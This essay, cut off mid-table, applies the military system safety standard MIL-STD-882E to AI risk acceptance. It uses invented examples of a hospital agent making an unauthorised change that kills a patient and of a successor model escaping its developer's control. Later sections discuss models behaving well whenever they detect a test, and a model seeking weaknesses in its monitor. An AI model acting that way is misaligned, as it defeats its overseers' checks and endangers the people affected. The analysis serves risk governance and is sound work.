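# MIL-STD-882E and tiered risk acceptance as a model for AI governance

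## The standard, its procedure and its vocabulary

MIL-STD-882E is the United States military's standard for system safety, the engineering discipline of finding the ways a system could hurt people or do damage and dealing with them during design instead of after an accident. It covers equipment, infrastructure and software, from first design to disposal. Engineers who follow it list every hazard they can find, rate each one by how bad the result could be and how likely it is, and reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. Nobody may expose people, equipment or the environment to the remaining risk until an official has accepted it on the record, and the bigger the risk, the more senior the official must be. This rule is the main reason to consider the standard as a model for companies that build AI.

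A Department of Defense instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), requires the lead systems engineer of an acquisition program (a funded effort to develop or buy a system) to apply the 882E method to safety, environmental and occupational health risks. Contractors must follow the standard when the government writes it into their contracts. Even then, only the definitions and general requirements apply automatically, roughly sixteen of about a hundred pages. Most of the rest describes optional tasks, which the government can order individually. The standard does not bind a company that sells nothing to the military, so an AI developer would have to adopt the procedure voluntarily, or a legislator would have to impose something like it.

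### Hazard, mishap, risk, acceptance

MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event or series of events that causes unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to property or the environment. A corroded fuel line is a hazard, and a fire it causes is a mishap. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with the probability that it will happen. Severity is rated in categories such as "Catastrophic" and risk in levels such as "High", so a hazard can be Catastrophic without being High risk if the mishap is unlikely enough.

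The word "unintentional" limits the standard to accidents, which excludes much of what AI companies worry about. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, the deaths are intended, and the standard has no category for them.

The standard's definitions have no entry for risk acceptance, but the rule about signatures implies that it is a documented decision by an authorised official to expose people, equipment or the environment to a known risk. The definitions do include "acceptable risk", which is whatever risk the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". There is no numerical threshold, and any level of risk can be accepted, though a High risk needs a more senior person to accept it. This makes the procedure usable where nobody can calculate a threshold, but the outcome depends heavily on who the official is, what that person knows and what pressure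 that person is under.

### The eight steps

Engineers normally take the steps in this order and go back where they need to.

1. Document the approach. The program manager, who is the government official running the program, and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards and who will accept the risks. They also set up a hazard tracking system, the log that holds every hazard for the life of the system.
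2. Identify hazards. Engineers work through the hardware, the software, the interfaces (including those with people) and the intended use, with records of past mishaps and lessons from similar systems to help them. They have to consider the public as well as the military's own personnel.
3. Assess the risk. Each hazard gets one of four severity categories and one of six probability levels, and a matrix turns the pair into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. Software needs an additional method, because past data cannot supply the probability that a software function will fail.
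4. Identify ways to reduce the risk. Engineers list the candidate measures and estimate what each would achieve. Removing the hazard altogether ranks first, and procedures and training rank last.
5. Reduce the risk. The program chooses among the measures by cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and carries them out.
6. Verify the reduction. By analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, engineers confirm that each measure is in place and that it works.
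7. Accept the risk. The component acquisition executive (the senior acquisition official of a military department or agency) signs for High risks, an official at the level of the program executive officer (who oversees several programs) for Serious ones, and the program manager for Medium and Low. Before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, a user representative, who speaks for those exposed, must formally agree.
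8. Manage the risk for the rest of the system's life. The program office keeps the log up to date after the system enters service, and a new hazard, or an old one that turns out to be worse than people thought, goes back for a new acceptance.

### From missiles to edition E

System safety developed in the US Air Force's ballistic missile programs of the early 1960s. The first standard for the whole Defense Department, MIL-STD-882, followed in July 1969. It was 22 pages long, according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › Historical Revision Information*, and it made a safety program compulsory for everything the department bought.

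*Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008) dates the addition of the signature to edition A of June 1977, which made risk acceptance central and added probability to the existing severity categories. It makes sense that risk acceptance and probability arrived together, since an official who knows only how bad a mishap would be has little basis for deciding whether to accept the risk. Edition B (1984) was the first to cover software in some detail, and edition C (1993) merged software and hardware analysis.

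Edition D, published in February 2000, was by contrast a shorter standard. The Pentagon was reforming its purchasing and wanted to tell contractors what result it needed and leave the method to them. The foreword to the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) kept the rule that the appropriate authority must accept the remaining risk, but the detailed task descriptions were removed. Government and industry both later wanted them back. Smith expected a modest "Revision 1" of edition D by the middle of 2009, but edition E appeared instead, on 11 May 2012. It restored the tasks, added a probability level for hazards that engineers have eliminated, and treated software more fully.

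The only amendment since then, Change 1 of 27 September 2023, concerns civilian harm. Hales explained in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023) that the Pentagon had promised, in an action plan on civilian harm, to include features such as a pre-planned abort after launch in the safety reviews of future weapons. Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and listed civilian harm requirements among the examples of what a program should identify at the start, but it did not change the eight steps.

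### A standard under review

The department has been considering what to do with edition E since February 2021, when it decided to set up a Joint System Safety Standards Working Group. Officials approved the group's charter that September. The group could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it in favour of one written outside government, or replacing parts of it with references to such standards.

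Federal policy favours outside standards where they are adequate, so the group looked for one first. It found 31 candidates and set ten requirements, all of which a replacement had to meet. The only contender left was GEIA-STD-0010, from the engineering society SAE International, and the group rejected it in December 2022. The faults Hales lists include the lack of a mandatory risk matrix and of any requirement to obtain approval before exposing people to a hazard. The Pentagon's own specialists thus treated risk acceptance before exposure as essential.

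*MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a briefing from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, reports that a technical team had compiled 62 gaps in edition E by October 2024. The briefing doesn't name the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern AI, though the group's structure includes the Pentagon's digital and AI office. If the group recommends keeping the standard and the Defense Standardization Council agrees, the Air Force will write an edition F in increments and then plan an edition G.

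Edition F had not appeared by the middle of 2026. A US Air Force safety supplement issued on 1 May 2026 still cites edition E with Change 1, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), listed Change 1 as active and most current that June. Edition F may have come out in the second half of the year, but no record of it has surfaced.

### Whether the standard covers AI

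AcqNotes, a reference website on defense purchasing, says that hazards of artificial intelligence "must be assessed as part of the System Safety process", but it gives no clear source. The mandatory sections of MIL-STD-882E do not mention artificial intelligence, and Change 1 was about something else.

The wording almost certainly comes from the Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guidebook* (2021), which has a nearly identical sentence with "need to be assessed" instead of "must be assessed". The difference matters a little because the guidebook's recommendations are not binding. The sentence may be older than 2021, since much of the guidebook's content came from a predecessor that the department had cancelled.

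The 882E method is compulsory for AI in defense systems, though only indirectly, because AI counts as software. The 2020 instruction requires the method for system-related hazards, and edition E defines software as any combination of computer instructions and data that enables a computer to perform computational or control functions. A trained AI model easily fits that definition. However, edition E contains no advice on rating a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line. On its system safety web page, the Department of Defense calls it "imperative" to develop the discipline further, given the AI features and the volume of software it expects.

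### Carrying the procedure over

Frontier developers, the best known of which are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangers the company tests for (help with making biological weapons, for instance) and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. These thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. The military procedure starts from one hazard in one use of one system and ends with the name of the person who accepted the risk. People who want to apply the procedure to AI usually want that named person, who can explain why the risk seemed worth running if a deployment goes wrong. The procedure also routinely sends riskier deployments to more senior people, without anyone having to decide to raise the alarm. It is unclear whether this would work for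 AI, because in the military a contractor builds the system and a government official accepts the risk, while a frontier developer normally does both.

Suppose a frontier developer sells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a customer's computers with little supervision. The agent does 2 million tasks a day, and some of the customers are hospitals. (The company and all its numbers are invented.) The agent hazard is that the agent makes an unauthorised change to a computer system that hospital patients depend on. For example, an administrator might ask it to free some disk space, and it might shut down a database from which the wards read drug doses. If a patient then receives the wrong dose and dies, that is the mishap. A nurse might notice the problem in time, in which case there was a hazard but no mishap.

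The company can count this one, at least in part. At two million tasks a day, or 730 million a year, an unauthorised change that happened once in ten million tasks would happen about 73 times a year, often enough to show up in the logs. The company would still have to estimate how often such changes kill patients, but it could start from a measured rate.

The same company has also trained a more capable successor, which it has not released but which its staff use internally to write code and run experiments. The loss-of-control hazard is that the successor escapes human control, with human extinction as a possible outcome. There are no recorded cases from which to calculate a rate per task, and the worst case would leave nobody alive to record it. The definition of a mishap still fits if "unintentional" refers to people's intentions rather than any aims the system may have, a point there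 was little reason to settle in 2012. The procedure still applies while the successor is kept in-house, because the standard requires a signature before people are exposed to the hazard, whether or not the system is sold. If the system could escape from the company's data centre, people outside are exposed from the day staff start using it, so the signature is due before then.

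## Rating how bad the outcome could be

Once engineers have identified a hazard, they rate how bad the resulting mishap could be. MIL-STD-882E defines four severity categories based on harm to people, harm to the environment and monetary loss. A mishap belongs in a category if it could meet any one of that category's criteria.

| Category | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
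| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one day of work | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
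| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

Monetary loss includes repairs, replacement, clean-up, the cost of injuries and any known resulting fines. If a frontier developer knew that a mishap would lead to a $10 million fine, it would therefore have to rate the mishap Catastrophic, the same category as mishaps that kill people.

The Catastrophic category begins at a single death and has no upper limit. This makes little difference for most military equipment, because a crash or an explosion on a test range rarely kills more than a few hundred people. But the AI hazards people worry about range from the death of one patient to human extinction, so the lack of an upper limit matters a lot.

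### Rating the two hazards

The agent hazard is Catastrophic because a patient could die, but the rating depends on the customer. If the agent deleted a similar database at a shoe shop, the shop might spend $20,000 rebuilding it, and the mishap would be Negligible. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and not vehicles in general. The company would have to log its hospital customers separately or rate the agent for every customer by the worst it could do in a hospital.

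The loss-of-control hazard could also end mildly. The successor might copy itself to a rented server, and engineers might find and delete the copy within a day at a cost of $50,000, which is again Negligible. The company could log this as one possible mishap and extinction as another. Extinction is rated Catastrophic, the same as the death of the patient who gets the wrong dose, although it kills about 8 billion people instead of one.

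### Eight thousand expected deaths

Expected deaths are the number of people a mishap would kill multiplied by the probability that it happens. Suppose the company somehow established that the chance of extinction was one in a million:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

The standard's lowest probability level for a hazard that still exists is Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A Catastrophic hazard with a probability just below that threshold is a Medium risk in the matrix, so a program manager may accept it without the user representative's agreement.

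By comparison, a hazard that is likely to kill one maintenance worker at some point in the system's life is Catastrophic and Occasional, which makes it a High risk. The component acquisition executive has to accept that risk, and the user representative has to agree first. So the most senior official in the procedure has to accept a risk of about one expected death, while an official two levels down can accept a risk of almost 8,000 expected deaths from extinction. The company would need to show that the chance of extinction was under one in 8 billion to bring the expected deaths below one, and even then the rating would not change.

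The figure of 8,000 expected deaths depends on the estimate of one in a million. If the true chance is one in a billion, the figure falls to 8, and if it is one in a hundred, it rises to 80 million. This is a fair objection to using expected deaths as a precise measure, but it applies at least as strongly to the existing procedure, in which the same guess decides whether the hazard goes to a program manager or to somebody more senior.

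Expected deaths also leave out the future births that extinction would prevent. About 130 million people are born each year, so at that rate the people never born would outnumber the dead after roughly 60 years. Philosophers disagree about whether never coming to exist is a loss to anyone, and no safety official will settle the question. An official who gives future people any weight will think 8,000 is too low.

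The severity table also omits whether the mistake could be corrected. System safety depends heavily on learning from accidents, and nobody would be left to do this after extinction. The table does use irreversibility, but only to separate Catastrophic environmental damage from Critical.

People could also permanently lose control of an AI system without many of them dying. If the system took over and kept everyone fed, the criteria for death and injury might not apply at all. The mishap would presumably still be rated Catastrophic because losses would exceed $10 million, even though the money isn't the main reason to worry about it.

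### Scales that start higher

Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of possible national emergencies, uses five levels of impact. In the 2023 edition, the lowest level covers one to eight deaths and the highest covers more than 1,000, with each cutoff about five times the previous one. A single death, which is enough for the top category in 882E, falls in the lowest British level. Like 882E's top category, the highest British level has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same rating as human extinction.

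Current thresholds for AI also start well above one death. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with European rules and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

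The older document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a much higher bar. It defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says that it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. To be tracked most closely, a danger must also threaten harm that is immediate or has no feasible remedy, a criterion that partly covers the lost chance to correct a mistake. The definition may change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way.

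Either of OpenAI's thresholds would separate the two example hazards. Extinction is far above both thresholds, and the agent hazard is below both unless one faulty update kills patients in many hospitals at once. A company using only these thresholds could therefore leave the agent hazard out of its assessment, whereas the military table would require someone to rate it. Neither of OpenAI's definitions has an upper limit, so an accident that killed 5,000 people and one that killed everybody would both count as severe harm.

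### How AI researchers redrew the table

In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, adapted the military table for Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. They considered the usual severity definitions insufficient for language models. They kept four categories, renamed the lower two Major and Minor, and removed the dollar figures. They also added new kinds of harm. The Critical category now included manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination that might put several people in hospital, as well as serious errors that affected many people.

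The Catastrophic category still began at one death, but the team added "direct harm", which they defined to include emotional injury, the denial of important services and the erosion of democratic structures. One of their examples is abusive content that makes someone suffer. Read literally, the definition puts a single cruel reply in the same category as a death. The team extended the top category to lesser harms, but the scale has no higher category to separate extinction from a single death.

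For example, one hazard in their sample was that state actors or others might use Codex to help build weapons or aerospace systems, causing civilian and military deaths. They rated it Catastrophic but Improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks, and their scheme classed that combination as "acceptable with management review". They rated biased code as Critical and Probable, which required stopping operations and fixing the problem at once.

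This was a reasonable order of priority for Codex, which was too weak to design a weapons system. The rating after safeguards is harder to defend. The team proposed limiting how fast people could use the model and how much nested code it would generate. With these limits, they lowered the severity from Catastrophic to Major and left the probability unchanged. The limits might make a weapon less likely, but they wouldn't reduce the number of people it would kill if somebody built one.

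Khlaaf revised the table in 2023 and removed the reference to hospital from the Critical category, so discrimination or manipulation counted if it might cause any mental or physical harm. The top category still began at a single death and had no upper limit.

### Three ways to repair the scale

The simplest fix is to add a category above Catastrophic. Officials would understand it immediately, and the company could borrow an existing boundary, such as the 50 deaths or $1 billion in OpenAI's compliance document. The agent hazard would stay where it is and the extinction entry would move up. But the new category would also have no upper limit, so a building collapse that killed 60 people would get the same rating as human extinction. Raising the boundary to a million deaths would prevent this, but then a disaster that killed 900,000 people would share a category with an accident that killed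 one.

A scale in powers of ten would avoid most of this. The dollar thresholds already rise by a factor of ten from one category to the next, and *MIL-STD-882E: Mandatory Definitions* (Rodriguez, 2012), a briefing on the then new edition, described the increase as logarithmic. If deaths followed the same pattern, the first band would run from 1 to 9, the second from 10 to 99, and the tenth, which would include extinction, from 1 billion to just under 10 billion. Together with the three lower categories, these ten bands would make 13 categories, and with five probability levels the matrix would grow from 20 cells to 65.

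An engineer could be wrong by two or three bands and still clearly separate the death of a single patient from the death of all humanity, which are nine bands apart. This weakens the main argument against so many bands, which is that nobody knows whether a partial loss of control would kill ten thousand people or ten million, so the engineers' choice would be close to arbitrary. A more serious problem is that Improbable has no lower limit. Unless the company also divided the probabilities below one in a million, its ratings would separate outcomes in that range by severity but not by likelihood.

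The most drastic repair is to define a class of outcomes that no official may accept. Many people would say that no employee of a company, however senior, is entitled to risk the lives of everyone on Earth, and a flat rule would also protect the official from pressure to sign. It would clearly depart from 882E, which lets somebody accept any level of risk. But nobody can prove that the chance of extinction from an advanced AI system is zero, so a rule against any chance at all would forbid the system, and a rule against chances above some threshold would again depend on a number nobody can measure. Staff who wanted to launch would also have a strong reason to record the hazard as less severe.

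There are precedents for a rule of this sort. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, the higher of its two capability levels, but only until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and described stronger safeguards for its release. The rule sets a condition for going ahead, which is probably the most that a company will impose on itself.

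The extra category looks like the best choice for a developer that wants to start now. It needs only one new boundary, and the developer could add a criterion for permanent loss of human control so that a takeover without deaths would qualify. The developer would also have to set up the matrix so that every risk in the new category goes to a senior official, however low its estimated probability.

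The standard allows changes like this within limits. A program may replace the published tables only with alternatives that are derived from them and formally approved under the policy of its military department or agency. The Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center, for example, issued its own tailored version of 882E. Splitting the Catastrophic category in two would seem to count as derivation, since everything in the new category would also be Catastrophic in the original. Adding a class of outcomes that nobody may accept is more doubtful, because it would change who can accept a risk, which a separate Defense Department instruction governs.

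An AI developer has no military department above it, so it would have to decide who approves its severity scale. A team that can change the scale could keep changing it until its own hazard is rated Marginal, so the approval should come from people who don't depend on the launch, such as the board or a regulator.

### Harm that somebody, or something, intended

All of this applies only to mishaps, which must be unintentional, but the definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. With AI, that question comes up in two different ways.

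An AI system may itself be pursuing a goal when it causes harm. The agent that shuts down the drug database is trying to free disk space, as the administrator asked, and nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what its makers intended, and argues that safety engineering has to include harm that arises from the intention itself. The military definition works well for this case because the administrator wanted the disk space but did not want the patient to die, so the death was unintentional.

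Loss of control is a harder case because of the word "unplanned" in the definition of a hazard. A capable system might plan its escape for weeks. If a machine's plan counts as a plan, the escape is not a mishap, and the procedure covers less of an AI system's behaviour the better the system is at planning. This can't be what anyone meant. According to Rodriguez, the drafters added "unplanned" to emphasise that mishaps are not typically planned events, which sounds more like a description of mishaps than a rule excluding planned ones. They also stretched the definition of a mishap when a group of users needed it, extending it to include environmental damage from planned events so that environmental specialists could use the same method.

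OpenAI's compliance document defines loss of control to include autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This only partly avoids the question of whether software can intend anything, since murder normally requires intent and someone would still have to judge what the system was aiming at. A company adopting 882E could more easily add a sentence to the standard's definition of a mishap saying that only people's intentions count.

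Misuse by people is the other problem, and that sentence would not solve it, because a person did intend the deaths. One could reply that only the developer's intentions matter, and the developer did not intend the deaths. Khlaaf and colleagues must have assumed something like this when they put malicious state actors in their hazard list. Khlaaf later justified this by arguing that security protects a system from its surroundings while safety protects the surroundings from the system, so a model that helps an attacker is a safety problem, and a threat can be a type of hazard.

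The Pentagon was more cautious when it added civilian harm to the standard in 2023. The definition that Hales reproduces covers civilian casualties from military operations during hostilities, and these may result from a planned attack. Change 1 addressed them through design requirements rather than classifying them as mishaps. A frontier developer could treat misuse the same way, by making it a design requirement that the model refuses to help with weapons. But a requirement has no severity rating, so nobody would have to sign for any risk that remained after the model met it.

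For that reason it would be better to widen the definition of a mishap to include harm that a malicious user intends but the developer does not. This would make the hazard log much longer and its entries harder to keep current, because attackers, unlike metal fatigue, look for ways around the engineers' precautions.

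## Estimating how likely the outcome is

Engineers rate a risk by combining its severity with one of six probability levels. The binding part of MIL-STD-882E describes these levels only in words, once for a single item, such as one aircraft, and once for a whole fleet. A non-binding appendix adds example numerical values.

| Level | Single item | Whole fleet | Example figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to happen often in its life | Happens continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
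| Probable (B) | Will happen several times in its life | Will happen frequently | 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to happen at some point in its life | Will happen several times | 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely in its life, but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 1 in a million to just under 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that one can assume it won't happen | Unlikely, but possible | Under 1 in a million |
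| Eliminated (F) | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | None |

The Department of Defense does not allow training, warnings or protective equipment to lower a hazard's probability level to Eliminated. The company could claim this level for the agent hazard if it removed the agent's access to hospital systems, but not if it only told the agent to be careful.

The figures are less precise than they look. According to McAllister and Turner's 2005 briefing *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, written when edition E was still a draft, a committee chose them. Each boundary is a tenth of the one above it until Remote, which covers a factor of a thousand because the committee had no levels left. The one-in-a-million boundary came from munitions, where it seemed out of reach, but the company's agent completes a million tasks in twelve hours.

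The standard generally calls for representative data over judgment when such data exist. When they don't, engineers have to rely on the verbal descriptions in the table. Software is a partial exception, because the standard specifies how much checking it needs instead of asking for a failure rate. In the memoir *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification*, the retired safety engineer Hegna (2019) objects that this leaves hardware and software risks in units that can't be compared. A company that wants to rank its AI hazards against each other therefore still has a reason to try to estimate their probabilities.

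### Mishaps per what?

In the appendix, a frequency is the actual or expected number of mishaps divided by a specified exposure, such as the life of one item, the number of missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or years of service.

The agent makes an unauthorised change about once in ten million tasks. Suppose that one such change in ten kills a patient. The chance of a fatal mishap is then one in 100 million per task, a hundred times below the boundary for Improbable. But the agent does 730 million tasks a year:

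730,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 7.3 expected mishaps a year

The level depends on which exposure the company chooses. In the table below, the agent works in 500 hospitals, which together admit 10 million patients a year.

| Exposure | Expected mishaps | Level by the example figures |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 0.00000001 | Improbable |
| One hospital admission | 0.00000073 | Improbable |
| One hour of the whole service | 0.00083 | Remote |
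| One hospital for a year | 0.015 | Probable |
| The whole service for a year | 7.3 | Frequent |

The same number of people die in every row. (One could argue about the last one, since seven deaths a year is hardly "continuous" and might be Probable in the words for a fleet. For a Catastrophic hazard, both levels lead to a High risk.)

The item is fairly obvious for a missile, but for an AI agent it could be a task, a running copy, a customer's installation or the model itself. Earlier editions differed even for ordinary equipment. McAllister and Turner noted that edition D's figures applied to an individual item and that edition C didn't specify. Edition E puts a single set of figures beside both the item and fleet descriptions, with a note that the fleet's size should be defined.

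In civil aviation too, a small failure rate adds up across a large fleet. Critical aircraft systems are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a system meeting this requirement would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They thought the requirement was reasonable, given that an aircraft has many critical systems.

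The exposure should match what the official is accepting. If the official is accepting a year of service to every customer, the company should count the mishaps it expects in that year. The standard requires a program to document its numerical definitions of probability but leaves the choice of exposure open, so a team that wanted a junior official to sign would naturally measure probability per task, which gives a lower figure. The people who approve the severity scale should therefore also fix the exposure before anybody rates a hazard.

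### What a clean test can prove

A company would rather not learn its mishap rate from dead patients, so it will want to test the agent first. Suppose that testers run n trials and see no failures. If the true chance of failure is p per trial, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

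To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, the company needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the company would need about 4.7 million trials in total.

Three million trials is not many for an AI company. The agent does that much work in 36 hours, and at an assumed ten cents per simulated task the test would cost $300,000. But a fatal mishap in every million tasks would mean 730 deaths a year. The requirement becomes much harder once the company states it for the whole service:

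| Claim about the whole service | Clean trials needed | Time at 2 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 expected mishap a year | 2.2 billion | 3 years |
| Under 1 in 10 a year (no longer Frequent) | 22 billion | 30 years |
| Under 1 in a million a year (Improbable) | 2.2 million billion | 3 million years |

The company can get a better estimate by testing for the unauthorised change instead of the death. The change is ten times as common in this example, and a simulator can detect it without modelling a ward of patients. The company would still have to estimate how often a change leads to a death.

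Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years, and running 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years. Flight computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

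They also looked at whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a curve to data from a real program and found that the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but that finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military command system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold while the total running time grew almost twelvefold. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain take a very long time to find.

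Littlewood and Strigini's own rule of thumb is even simpler than 3/n. If observers start out knowing nothing about a program and it runs for some period without failing, they should give it a 50% chance of running for the same period again, so a thousand hours without failure justify even odds on another thousand. Anyone who claims a million hours on that evidence must be relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

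AI developers have some advantages over NASA. Copies of a model are cheap to run, and many tasks don't have to happen in real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and testers can process each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion missions. They considered this irrelevant to flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but an agent that answers occasional requests from a hospital administrator is somewhat closer to the slow system.

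Even when tests are easy to run, they may not resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and that the same program can be much more reliable for one customer than for another. Three million tidy simulated requests reveal little about how a system will behave in a hospital whose drug database has a misleading name. A person or program also has to judge whether each trial failed. If an automated grader misses a certain kind of harmful change, the company could run a billion trials and never detect one.

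In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the basic message of their earlier work was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which moved the doubt to the test equipment and the software that judges the results. They said they had never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding category but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

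### Why loss of control is harder

All these calculations assume that the company can recognise a failure, repeat the trial and carry on. Most of those assumptions do not hold for the loss-of-control hazard.

Engineers in other fields also often have to assess accidents with no past cases. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of core damage by adding up the probabilities of the sequences of smaller failures that could lead to it, using data on how often parts such as valves and pumps fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers can combine the failure rates of a power grid's generators and transformers, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates.

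The unit of exposure is also unclear. The company could state the chance of losing control per task, per month of internal use, per model, or per century of AI development by everyone. An aircraft fleet can have 0.1 expected crashes a year for decades, but extinction happens at most once, so its probability can't be a long-run frequency and has to be somebody's degree of belief about a single event.

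The 3/n bound from testing holds only if the system treats a test like any other task. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that testers increasingly struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it. If the successor behaves well whenever it suspects a test, 3 million clean trials bound only how often it misbehaves when it is suspicious. Even when a model doesn't detect the test, failing to bring out a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the ability is absent, so capability tests give only a lower bound on what the model can do.

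Many identical copies of the successor run at once, so a prompt or situation that makes one misbehave may make all of them misbehave. Running 10,000 copies without trouble on Monday is therefore weak evidence about how they will behave in a new situation on Tuesday. Shared errors also matter when the company uses one model to monitor another. Suppose that the successor misbehaves on one task in a thousand, and that the monitor would miss a bad action on one task in a thousand. A bad action gets through once in a million tasks if these errors are independent, but once in a thousand if they fall on the same tasks.

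Experiments with ordinary software suggest that independence is a bad assumption. Butler and Finelli describe a test by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Part of the reason, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one program is more likely to defeat another. Two AI models trained on much the same text probably have more in common than two human programming teams. Unlike a flight computer, a capable successor might also look for weaknesses in the monitor.

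Finally, each new model changes the conditions. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how far a developer's track record should count. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no prior view, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company that has safely released ten models, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh is not safe enough. This understates the risk because it treats the eleventh model as comparable to the first ten, even though it was trained to be more capable. It also assumes that the first ten were safe enough, and the absence of disasters so far is poor evidence of that.

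Engineers faced most of these obstacles before AI. Early spacecraft and reactors had no accident record. Redundant computers on aircraft can share a design error. The American telephone network met a requirement of three minutes' downtime a year until January 1990, when a single programming fault spread through its long-distance switches, which all ran the same software. Nearly every new software system differs from its predecessor in ways that nobody knows how to measure. Aviation never really solved the problem of proving that software is safe enough, either. Littlewood and Strigini bluntly paraphrased the software guidance for civil aircraft as requiring a very low failure probability and, because nobody could prove one, accepting some other, insufficient method.

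Behaviour that changes under test is the closest to a new obstacle, though Volkswagen's diesel cars showed it before 2015. Their software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until the test ended. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, and investigators eventually found it in the code. A model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and investigators could not find it by reading the code.

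### Estimating anyway

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 for using probabilities for design faults, although some practitioners they respected firmly opposed this as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. They reasoned that people who argue about whether one safety practice is better than another are arguing about which makes accidents rarer, so they already rely on probabilities, and it helps to state them. It is also useful to know if the calculation shows little ground for confidence before deployment.

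I find this mostly persuasive for risk acceptance, because an official who signs off on a risk without estimating its likelihood is still acting as though that likelihood were low enough.

 

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI. The technique rose to prominence in the Apollo program and spread to nuclear power and chemical plants. Assessors write down a chain of events that leads from a feature of the AI system to a harm, estimate the chance of each step given the steps before it, and multiply the estimates. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each one. They then assign the result to one of nine likelihood bands, which range from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. Unlike the military scale, these bands distinguish between probabilities below 1 in a million.

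Here is how two assessors might treat the extinction entry for the successor over one year of internal use. All the numbers are invented.

| Step, given the steps before it | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| The successor tries to escape | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
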